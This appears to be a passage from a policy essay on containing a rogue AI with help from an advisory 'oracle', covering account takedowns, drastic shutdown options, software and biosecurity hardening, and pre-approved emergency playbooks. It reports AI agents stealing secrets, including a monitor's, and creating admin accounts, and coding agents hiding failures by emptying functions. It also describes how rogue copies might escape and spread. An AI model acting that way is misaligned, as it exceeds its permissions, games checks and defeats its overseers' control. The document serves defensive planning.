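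The oracle can instead make its plan harder to spoil by telling the committee in advance which accounts to close if the copies move to another provider, and what to do if they stop communicating. If these instructions cover 90% of the moves that would otherwise spoil the plan, q falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that the plan survives six hours rises from 3% to 70%. Meeting six times as often would improve the odds by less.

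Such a plan can easily become too long for people to approve. If the rogue AI has five sensible moves at each stage, there are 125 possible sequences over three stages and nearly ten million over ten. The oracle could write a reply to each sequence, but no committee could read them all. It would do better to look for a few actions that work against most of them.

The figure of 360 moves also exaggerates the AI's advantage, because many useful moves take longer than a minute. Moving a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes 800 seconds, so a copy could move at most 27 times in six hours. If each relocation has a 1% chance of spoiling the plan, the plan has a 76% chance of surviving all 27. The AI may also be slowed to human speed while it waits for a payment to clear or for somebody to approve a new account.

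The Hugging Face incident shows how quickly both the AI agents and the people containing them acted. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account, which staff deleted eight hours later. A week earlier, in the attack on Hugging Face, agents had gone from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, during which a committee that met every six hours would have met twice.

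The July repairs also went out of date quickly. Staff blocked the weaknesses they had found on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Stopping the runs finally worked, because the agents could not use anything they had discovered once they were no longer running.

### What defenders control

Outside a single company, the closest equivalent to stopping the runs is taking away the rogue AI's computers. The AI can take far more actions than its opponents and still lose if they control the chips, electricity and cloud accounts it depends on.

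A thousand copies of a rogue AI that each need thirteen chips would occupy 13,000 chips. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, the copies would need about 13 megawatts, roughly as much as ten thousand American homes. That is too much to run unnoticed in a few garages, so the copies would have to rent space in data centres, whose operators know how much power each customer uses, or spread across many smaller sites.

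Cloud providers can also act faster than most defenders. The hospital crews had to clean infected machines one at a time, but a provider can close a thousand accounts with one command. If it knows which accounts to close, its removal rate hardly depends on the infection's size. A few providers acting together could remove most of the copies on rented machines in an afternoon, and stricter identity checks would then slow their return.

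Knowing which accounts to close is the difficult part, and an oracle could be very good at it. Given billing records, network traffic and samples of the rogue AI's activity, it might recognise patterns that human analysts would take months to find. It could also prepare all the closures so that every provider acts in the same minute. If one provider closed its accounts on Monday and another on Wednesday, copies at the second would have two days to move elsewhere.

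The providers would still need to agree to close the accounts. Some accounts would belong to paying customers whose computers the AI had broken into, and a provider might fear lawsuits if it cut off a hospital or a bank. A government could order the closures, but only in its own country, and earlier calculations showed that a coalition gains little if one holdout lets the copies regrow. Copies on hijacked machines have no account to close, so somebody has to contact the owner, who may need the machine, and persuade them to switch it off.

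Ordinary institutions can take days to act on such requests. The agency behind Australia's Medicare portal needed four days to take it offline after reading OpenAI's warning. A population of AI copies that doubles every two weeks would grow by about 22% in four days, which would make little difference to the outcome, but one that doubles every hour would occupy everything it could reach long before the four days were over.

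People with good advice have a reasonable chance against a rogue AI that has to pay for its computers, but very little against one that can steal suitable computers within minutes. Which kind they face depends mostly on how many powerful computers are poorly protected. Governments and companies can secure these machines and build safeguards into chips and cloud services, but only before the AI escapes.

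An AI could also avoid the contest by staying small. Fifty copies might earn money unnoticed for a year while improving themselves or making themselves useful to people who would later protect them. The containment window would be long because the population would hardly grow, but nobody would know it was open. An alerting oracle with access to the right records would help more here than faster decisions.

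### Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and tool AI

If the copies had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three that a government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the use of specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of them was reliable, and that each would be very hard to carry out and could itself do catastrophic damage.

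A nuclear explosion far above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. The United States set off a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, according to the news site 112.ua. The explosion put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. But the pulse only reaches places in its line of sight, which from that height is about 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole planet would take more than thirty such explosions, and shielded computers might survive them. The explosions would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and food stores, and other nuclear powers might mistake the first one for an attack on them.

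A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage. It would stop copies from moving between networks and give people time to search for them. One approach would be to disrupt the systems that let separate networks exchange data. According to the 112.ua summary, this might be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes. A shutdown would also leave existing copies running inside their data centres, and they could resume spreading when the connections came back. Defenders would have to find nearly all of them before then, without the network they normally use to coordinate. They would also need another way to get the oracle's advice to the people who have to follow it.

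Disconnecting a single provider or country is more practical, and it might be enough if an oracle could show where most of the copies were. Disconnection would interrupt payments and medical services there, but the rest of the world could keep working and send help.

An oracle could also help a government decide whether to use any of these options at all. Let q be the chance that the rogue AI would otherwise cause a disaster, s the chance that the option would prevent it, L the damage the disaster would do and H the damage the option itself would do. Using the option is worthwhile only if

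**q × s × L > H**

An option that would do a fifth as much damage as the disaster is worth using only if q × s is above 20%. Officials who see a 50% chance of disaster and a 30% chance that the option would prevent it get 15% and should hold back. If the oracle convinces them that the chance of disaster is 90%, they get 27% and should go ahead, unless something less destructive would also work. The oracle's estimates would matter enormously in such a decision, but so would any doubt about its honesty, because a hostile oracle could do more harm by recommending the pulse than most rogue AIs could do by themselves.

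The third option, tool AI, would be a specialised system that finds and disables the rogue copies. It would not have to black out a continent, and it could respond minute by minute, as the rogue AI does. But many of the copies would be on private computers, so the tool would have to enter and change machines without their owners' permission. If it mistook a hospital's scheduling software for a rogue copy, it could repeat the mistake in every hospital that used the same software. An oracle could design the tool and predict many of its errors. People would then have to either approve each of the tool's actions, which would slow it to human speed, or let it act without their approval.

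## Defences built before a threat appears

Approval doesn't delay the response to an emergency if people gave it years earlier, and this is the strongest case for an oracle that only gives advice. Governments and companies could ask it which weaknesses an attacker would use and spend several years removing them, leaving nothing to decide when the attack comes. Even a strict oracle would be useful for this, because people would have years to think of the right questions. They could also check the answers slowly, since no threat would be growing in the meantime. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of RAND's research on advanced AI is that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

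Security engineers call such changes hardening. They weaken an attack without anyone having to notice it first.

### Software with fewer ways in

Slammer entered its targets by sending Microsoft's database software more data than it had reserved memory for. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory and let the worm run its own code. Programmers call this a memory-safety bug, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to such bugs. C and C++ allow them, but Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause them before the program runs.

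Google now writes much of its new Android code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety bugs had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google's C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 of these vulnerabilities per million lines. Its five million lines of Rust had produced one, which engineers caught before release. The Rust rate is very uncertain because it rests on one bug, and people have had longer to find faults in the older code, but these factors probably don't explain such a large gap. Developers also spent 25% less time reviewing Rust changes, so Google benefited even without an attack.

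A stronger protection is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It has been extremely expensive. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 years of one person's work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort grows with the square of a program's length:

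**effort = 20 person-years × (lines of code / 10,000)²**

Verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times as fast. Verifying Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without that speedup. The rule behind these estimates helps explain why engineers have mostly verified small programs, but it rests on very little data, and an oracle might find much shorter proofs.

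AI has already made some narrower proofs cheap. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026). A separate program checked the proofs, which cover only simple programs on one type of processor. In *Heimdall* (2026), AI agents translated small programs that run inside Linux into Rust for about three dollars each. Software fully verified that 109 of the 115 translations behaved like the originals. But a translation that behaves like the original also keeps any mistakes in the original's logic.

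Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the difficult part. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, likewise notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a specification can help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules. It found 11 by reviewing the code alone and 20 when researchers also told it which rule to check.

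In a separate round, the researchers found new flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, and Caliptra, a component meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved software. So even the components that secure systems are built on need repairs. An oracle could help by working out the rules that programmers never wrote down, though people would have to confirm that those rules were right.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

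Most existing C and C++ code has not yet been rewritten in a newer language. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that programs can run to millions of lines, few people are expert in both languages, and a method that works for one program rarely works for another. A rewrite in 2026 suggests that AI can overcome much of this difficulty.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, moved Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time as they rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig, and after 11 days the Rust version passed every test on all six platforms. At public prices this would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

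Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude agreeing on rules for translating Zig into Rust. The agents then translated 1,448 files, and two other agents looked for faults in each change. At first none of the code worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling, and then worked through the failing tests. These tests were essential because they make more than a million checks and, being written in a third language, worked on both versions of Bun.

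The agents needed supervision. Some interfered with one another's unsaved work, and others made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions. The new version also introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in making the project look impressive. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it contained the unreleased version of Bun. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was using the new version in a real product, but not his figures for cost or quality.

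Agents did this work by editing files, running programs, reading the errors and trying again. A drafting oracle could write the same translation, but people would have to run the tests and report the results to it, or set up ordinary software to do so. A superintelligence would probably need fewer attempts, so these extra steps might not add much time.

Reading the result would take longer. The final change added just over a million lines, which would take about 25 working weeks to read at 1,000 lines an hour. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied heavily on the tests and the reviewing agents. Hospitals and power companies whose software lacks good tests would need to write some first.

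Even so, this is good evidence that writing code need not delay hardening. At Bun's cost per line, translating all of Linux would cost about $12 million. It would surely cost more in practice, because Linux has to work with a vast range of hardware, but a government could easily pay ten times as much.

### Clean air and the reproduction number

Clean indoor air protects people roughly as Rust protects computers. It can push the reproduction number, R (how many others each infected person infects), below 1 without anyone having to follow advice. If R is 2 and cleaner air prevents 60% of infections, R falls to 0.8. The table shows the course of an outbreak that begins with 100 infected people.

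| Rounds of infection | New cases if R = 2 | New cases if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 33 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 11 |

With the cleaner air, the outbreak dies out after infecting about 500 people, even if nobody notices it. If R had been 3, the same measure would have reduced it only to 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing. But it would take six times as long to double, and people could stop it by preventing 17% of the remaining infections, compared with 67% of infections without the cleaner air. Clean air can therefore make an emergency response much easier even when it isn't enough by itself.

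Infected people breathe out particles that can hang in the air for hours. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of these particles is inversely proportional to the removal rate, so going from two air changes an hour to five cuts it by 60%. Building owners can do this with fresh air, filters or ultraviolet lamps, which disable germs as air passes through the light. In a hospital experiment in Lima, published in 2009, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with fewer than 10% of those that breathed ward air when ultraviolet lamps were on. Newer lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can shine on occupied parts of a room, but few buildings have them.

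Cleaning the air in only some buildings reduces R by a smaller percentage than it reduces infections inside them. If it prevents 80% of infections there, but only half of all infections happen in those buildings, an R of 2 falls to 1.2. Someone talking face to face may also infect the other person before the air has mixed, and air filters don't remove germs from food or water.

Air-filtering equipment need not be expensive. If a filter unit costs $300 and serves a classroom of 25 pupils, it costs $12 per pupil, plus electricity and replacement filters. However, designers usually plan ventilation for comfort. In 2023, American ventilation engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but building owners can ignore it unless a law requires them to follow it.

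Respirators protect the wearer in any building. A reusable one lasts for months and filters out nearly all fine particles if it fits well. At an assumed $50 each, equipping the tenth of Americans whom Esvelt considers essential would cost about $1.7 billion. If the respirators were stored in a warehouse, someone would have to decide to hand them out. Giving them to workers in advance would remove that step, though workers would still have to put them on.

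### Checks on DNA orders, cloud accounts and chips

Someone building a pathogen may need to order DNA from a company that makes it. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and staff can check who the customer is. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that American rules were still incomplete in mid-2025. It also asks whether a laboratory in another country would fill a suspicious order for enough money. Screening is a weakest-link defence, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen. An oracle could improve screening by judging what unfamiliar sequences would do, and so catch dangerous ones that a list would miss.

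Similar checks could slow a rogue AI. If a computer's owner limits its outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte of model weights takes more than nine days, instead of the 13 minutes in the earlier example. Such a limit suits computers that hold valuable weights and mostly send out text, but many cloud customers need faster connections. Cloud companies can also verify the identity of anyone who rents many chips, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for foreign customers.

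Chips could go further and run only while their owner keeps renewing a licence. A rogue AI would then struggle to keep using stolen chips, unless it found a flaw like the one in Caliptra. But whoever issued the licences could switch off other people's computers, so many governments would reject such chips from a foreign supplier.

### Who builds the protection

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) argued against one institution imposing protections like these on everyone else, as a company or government with an oracle might be tempted to do. He distinguished a "pivotal act", in which one institution changes the world's course by itself, from a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each contribute to the change. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to shut down equipment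 running rogue AI. One institution could force this system on the world, or states and companies could separately design the devices and install them in their own territories.

Critch expected the joint process to need more coordination but to be safer and more practical. The world would change piece by piece, and people could correct mistakes along the way. A laboratory that planned to act alone would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also need staff willing to violate other people's property and borders, and its own chief executive might reasonably fear such staff.

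Replying below the article, Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than a forcible act only because it was vague. Another commenter pointed out that any system able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated, and so probably hackable.

These objections to the pulse devices are strong but hardly apply to most of the other measures. A school can clean its air without inspecting the school next door, and a company can rewrite its software without anyone's permission. Each gains some protection even if nobody else does the same. An oracle could therefore help many separate institutions without putting one of them in charge, as long as they all had access to its advice.

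### Neglect and slow installation

People often know what to do and still don't do it. The United States used up much of its national stock of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived, although the need to buy more was clear without a superintelligence's advice. Incentives explain part of this neglect. A landlord who installs air filters pays the whole bill, while most of the benefit goes to tenants and the people they would otherwise have infected.

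An oracle could at least show which measures give the most protection for the money. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster, L the damage it would do, s the share of that damage a measure would prevent, and C the measure's yearly cost, then

**benefit per dollar = p × L × s / C**

Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. Air filters that cost $5 billion a year and prevent 10% of the damage return $4 for every dollar. DNA screening that costs $100 million a year and prevents 5% returns $100 for every dollar, so it should come first. These figures are invented, and human experts would disagree about all the real ones. Better estimates from an oracle could settle many arguments about what to buy, but legislators might still refuse to pay for protection against a disaster that may not happen before the next election.

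Measures that are also useful in ordinary years have a better chance of being adopted before a threat appears. Clean air should also reduce colds and flu, and Google's developers had a reason to use Rust even if nobody attacked Android. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a competitive reason, arguing that a country that adopts advanced AI later but handles its accidents better could overtake one that adopted it first. An oracle would help more by looking for other measures of this kind than by giving another warning.

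Installation would still take years. If owners replaced the ventilation in 5% of buildings each year, half the buildings would have clean air after ten years. Even that would help. If full coverage cut infections by 60% and half coverage by 30%, an R of 2 would fall to 1.4, and cases would take about twice as long to double. DNA screening gives much less protection when only half the companies take part. An oracle might therefore recommend measures that help even when only partly adopted, even if others would work better once everyone had them.

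Secure software can also be slow to develop and adopt. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections that took ten years to develop. Few people use it, partly because they would have to rewrite applications designed for the unverified OpenSSL. An oracle could write a verified replacement for OpenSSL that works with those applications, which would remove one of the main reasons not to switch.

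### Threats that nobody planned for

Hardening might also prepare people for the wrong attack. Jackson applies an argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems because their parts fail in combinations nobody foresees. If the parts are also closely connected, one failure causes the next before anyone understands what is happening. More safety devices may not help, because they can also fail or interact in unexpected ways.

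Some defences don't depend on predicting the threat. An air filter removes particles that carry an unknown virus as well as those that carry measles. Memory-safe software blocks a class of attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet. An oracle could also recommend making systems less dependent on each other, for example with hospital equipment that keeps working when the network is down. The oracle would foresee more than human planners, but if Perrow is right, it would still miss something, so people would also need ways to respond.

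### Advice that reveals an attack

A full answer to a defensive question can also serve as instructions for an attacker. To prepare, a health ministry might ask which altered virus would do the most damage, and a complete answer would describe a weapon. The danger is greatest for weaknesses that take years to fix, because anyone who steals the answer can use it throughout that time.

An honest oracle can withhold details as long as it admits to doing so. It could tell the ministry how clean the air needs to be without describing the virus it has in mind. It could also give a DNA company software that screens orders and returns only "accept" or "refuse", so the staff never see the list of dangerous sequences. An attacker who obtained the software could still test guesses, so the company would need to limit how many orders anyone could test.

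If the oracle suddenly ranked the protection of wheat above everything else, readers would guess that wheat was vulnerable, even without further details. Withholding details also makes advice harder to check, because an official who can't see the reason for a billion-dollar programme has to trust the oracle or find a few experts with security clearance to review it. General measures such as clean air largely avoid this problem, since officials can recommend them publicly for familiar reasons.

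### Hardening against a superintelligent attacker

Recent writers disagree about whether any of this would hold against an attacker as intelligent as the oracle. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* claims that hardening the whole world would be the hardest thing humanity has ever done and "almost surely wouldn't work". Even if governments secured every network and DNA company, a rogue superintelligence could still start a religion, buy robots to build a secret laboratory, or find a route people can't imagine. The paper also argues that an AI clever enough to secure the whole internet would almost surely be dangerous itself. An aligned oracle would not pose that danger, but people would still have to trust the code it gave them.

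Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, are more hopeful, because even a superintelligence has to obey the limits of mathematics and physics. One of their examples is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. An encrypted four-letter message could equally mean WAIT or FLEE, depending on the key, so no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the encrypted text alone. The attacker would have to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over.

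Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve access. If an attacker has a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, and these chances are independent, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading all three. But a superintelligence might find one argument that works on all of them, or bypass them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer their view as a hypothesis and don't expect perfect protection. They hope to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

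How defences are combined also matters. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) favour several imperfect layers. If an attack must get through five independent layers and each stops half of all attempts, only about 3% succeed. But they warn that victory in a single area may be enough for a takeover. If an attacker can choose among five areas, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 77%. Defensive AI would also have to obey the law, while a rogue AI could steal money and break into any computer it found useful.

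The pessimists are probably right about an attacker that can invent weapons nobody has thought of. A weaker attacker has fewer alternatives, and the AI that spreads most easily is likely to be weaker than the best systems. Seth Herd, commenting on the post by otto.barten and Martin, called defences built in advance a stopgap that might provide months or years of extra safety. Even a few extra weeks could give a group of hospitals that needs ten days enough time to respond.

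## Contingency playbooks drafted by the oracle and authorized in advance

Those hospitals could also shorten the ten days. They spend most of that time drafting, checking and approving a plan and agreeing who does what, and they could do nearly all of this before an attack. With a pre-authorized playbook, the people in charge approve a contingency plan's triggers, actions and limits before an emergency, so nobody has to make a new decision during it. Participants in the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues wanted such a plan in place before the crisis.

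Unlike hardening, a playbook gives no protection until somebody notices the threat. But it can include measures that would be intolerable in ordinary times, such as cutting every hospital in a region off from the internet.

### The parts of a playbook

The table shows the seven parts of a playbook, with an invented example for the hospitals.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which signs start the plan | The same unknown program appears in two hospitals within an hour |
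| Evidence required | How sure people must be | Engineers at both hospitals find it in their own logs |
| Action | What happens | Cut the links between hospitals and block the program's traffic |
| Person empowered | Who may start it | The security officer on duty at any of the hospitals |
| Limits | What nobody may do under the plan | Disconnect intensive care, or delete patient records |
| Expiry | When the powers end | After 24 hours, unless the directors vote to extend them |
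| Review | Who examines what happened | An outside panel, within a week |

The plan should include expiry and review, even though neither helps in the first hour, because directors who would refuse to give a duty officer open-ended power over their networks might well give her 24 hours of it. The plan also needs deputies. If she and two deputies can each be reached 90% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that nobody answers is one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for her alone.

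### From a list of threats to a rehearsal

An oracle could do much of the drafting, but people would have to choose, approve and practise the plans. Completing each of these steps in advance leaves less to do when a threat appears.

| Drafting stage | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| The oracle lists possible threats, and officials choose which to plan for | None yet |
| They agree which signs to watch for and who will watch | Removes "ask" and may shorten "detect" |
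| The oracle writes the actions | Removes most of "answer" |
| Engineers try the actions on test systems, and outside experts look for mistakes | Removes most of "check" |
| Officials set the evidence required, the limits and the expiry, and directors or legislators approve the plan | Removes "decide" |
| Suppliers and neighbouring institutions sign agreements about who does what | Removes "coordinate" |
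| Everyone rehearses | Shortens "implement" |

In the hospital example, detection would still take two days. Engineers might need six hours to confirm that the signs match the trigger, and rehearsed crews might finish in one day instead of one and a half, for a total of three and a quarter days. A program that doubles daily from one machine would have infected about ten machines by then, compared with about a thousand after ten days. An alerting oracle could remove most of the detection time. During the emergency it would only have to identify the right playbook, which a low-bandwidth oracle could do with a single number.

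An oracle could draft a thousand playbooks in an afternoon, but a committee that takes two weeks to examine each one would get through only 26 a year. Officials would therefore want the oracle to rank threats by how much a playbook would help, rather than by how dangerous they are. The playbook for a very dangerous threat can wait if people could handle the threat in time without one.

Rehearsals expose faults that careful reading misses, such as a supplier's emergency number that nobody answers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis,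 so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they couldn't tell which to protect first. An oracle could supply that assessment in advance, and governments could agree on the threshold at the same time.

### How sure officials should be before they act

Suppose acting costs C and averts a loss of L if the threat is real. If p is the probability that it is real, acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or

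**p > C / L**

This is the same kind of comparison a government would make before using an electromagnetic pulse, rearranged into a threshold that officials can write down years ahead.

Suppose a playbook shuts down part of a country's internet, which costs $10 billion and averts $1 trillion of damage if the threat is real. Officials should then use it if the threat has more than a 1% chance of being real. A real threat begins in one week out of 10,000, or about once in 190 years. The country's detector catches 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 1% of weeks without one.

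An alarm from such a good detector might seem certain to clear a 1% threshold. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is genuine is

**(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098**

or 0.98%, which is just too low. Quiet weeks are so much more common than real threats that there are about 100 false alarms for each true one. For every real threat it caught, the government would use the playbook 102 times and spend $1.02 trillion to avert $1 trillion.

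The result depends heavily on how often real threats occur, and nobody can measure that for events this rare. If they began in one week out of 5,000, the same alarm would have a 1.9% chance of being genuine, and the government should act. An oracle's estimate of that frequency could determine whether the government acts, but officials would have hardly any record to check it against.

Better evidence would help more. If an oracle raised a false alarm in only one of every 100,000 quiet weeks and still caught 99% of real threats, 91% of its alarms would be genuine. A second opinion from a separate laboratory would also help. Suppose the laboratory confirms 90% of real threats and 10% of false alarms. If it confirms an alarm from the original detector, the chance that the alarm is genuine is about 8%, well above the threshold. But the laboratory will miss one real threat in ten, and the threats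 it does confirm will grow while it works.

Officials can also start with a cheaper step. If disconnecting a few exposed systems costs $100 million and averts $100 billion in losses, it is worth doing when the chance of a real threat exceeds 0.1%, and the first alarm puts the chance above that. The government could disconnect those systems at once and wait for the laboratory's answer before deciding on the $10 billion shutdown.

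Even if a better estimate put the chance that an alarm is real slightly above 1%, few governments would keep following the rule. They would have to shut down part of the internet about every two years, nearly always for nothing, and most ministers would never see it work. By the third false alarm, voters would probably want the playbook abolished. A playbook for a rare threat needs a much better detector than the formula alone requires, or a first action mild enough for people to tolerate.

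### Four plans that people approved in advance

Stock-exchange circuit breakers come closest to this kind of playbook. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The trigger is a public number, and the action is mild and expires by itself. In March 2020 the 7% rule halted trading four times, three of them within six minutes of the opening, and each time the market reopened on schedule. It is hard to tell how much the pauses helped, and the index still closed 12% down on 16 March.

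American regulators had to revise their rules. In May 2010 share prices plunged about 9% and largely recovered within minutes, but the first threshold was then 10%, so trading never stopped. Regulators later lowered the threshold and added limits for individual shares. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause at 5% and a full closure at 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the closure could trap them, so the rule may have sped up the fall it was meant to slow. Regulators suspended it that evening.

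President Eisenhower gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons so that they could respond if the president was dead or out of contact. He started in the mid-1950s with air defence over American territory. In late 1959, he approved instructions that let top commanders respond quickly with nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Archive's examples of this later authority are a sudden Soviet attack on major American forces in Europe and a missile attack on the United States when nobody could reach the president.

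The instructions had several of the seven parts. The Atlantic commander's copy, published by the U.S. State Department as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, includes a procedure for confirming that a nuclear attack has occurred and a requirement to warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that he may recall them before they reach their targets. The instructions were stricter for some actions than for others. The National Security Archive notes that presidents would accept almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

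No commander ever used the authority, so it passed the most important test. But it spread beyond the top commanders. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, lost contact with Washington for part of every day, and he gave the authority to officers below him, whose ships and bases regularly lost contact with his headquarters. The condition that a commander could not reach the president was meant for a catastrophe, but ordinary radio trouble in the Pacific also met it. In 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president.

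REMAP-CAP is a clinical trial for severe pneumonia that began recruiting in 2016. Its designers had seen trials start too late to help in the 2009 flu pandemic, so they wrote a section of the protocol for the next pandemic and left it dormant. They activated it for COVID-19 and enrolled their first patient with the disease on 9 March 2020. The trial later found that drugs blocking interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation, reduced hospital deaths among critically ill patients from 36% to 27%.

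The head start was only ten days. RECOVERY, the British trial that showed the value of dexamethasone, had no dormant protocol, but British regulators moved quickly and it enrolled its first patient on 19 March. It also produced its steroid result first, because it recruited far more patients. Advance approval probably helps more in countries with slower regulators. The Tumaini vaccine trial in the Congo, for example, was still waiting for approval five months into the Ebola outbreak.

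The mobilization timetables of 1914 worked as designed and left leaders with almost no choice. Germany's general staff planned to fight a two-front war by attacking France first, through Belgium, and had stopped updating a separate plan for fighting Russia alone. On 1 August, a mistaken report from London led the Kaiser to believe Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men and trains. Three days later, German troops invaded Belgium and Britain entered the war.

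Historians disagree about how far the timetables caused the war, since several governments were willing to fight, and a general from the railway section later argued that his staff could have turned the trains around. But the Kaiser was discussing this with Moltke on the day Germany mobilized, far too late to ask for a second plan. An oracle could have written him a dozen alternatives beforehand, and it might also have found a way to halt mobilization partway without leaving the army exposed, which none of the great powers had prepared.

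### Who may act when an AI escapes control

Plans for a rogue AI are much less complete than these four. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by the research group Apollo Research, mostly covers prevention. It advises companies to limit where they deploy an AI, what the AI can access and what it may do without asking. It recommends "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but leaves their contents to others. The paper is a guide to hardening by the definition used here.

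Their work does clarify which emergencies a playbook could help with. They divide incidents into deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which people can stop only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, by which they mean human extinction. Most published scenarios fall into the middle group. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing in resilience now to restrict what an AI could attack, because no response would help afterwards.

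RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. It also notes that detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, so the company that would lose most from a shutdown may also be the only one that knows it is needed.

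Others have proposed scales that could serve as triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has levels of severity, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work, so a playbook would have to start at a lower level. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* puts eight criteria in sequence to decide when a country should involve other countries, and stresses that this has to happen while cooperation can still contain the damage.

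*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Officials therefore know to watch for such incidents, but the listing alone doesn't give them a prepared action to take.

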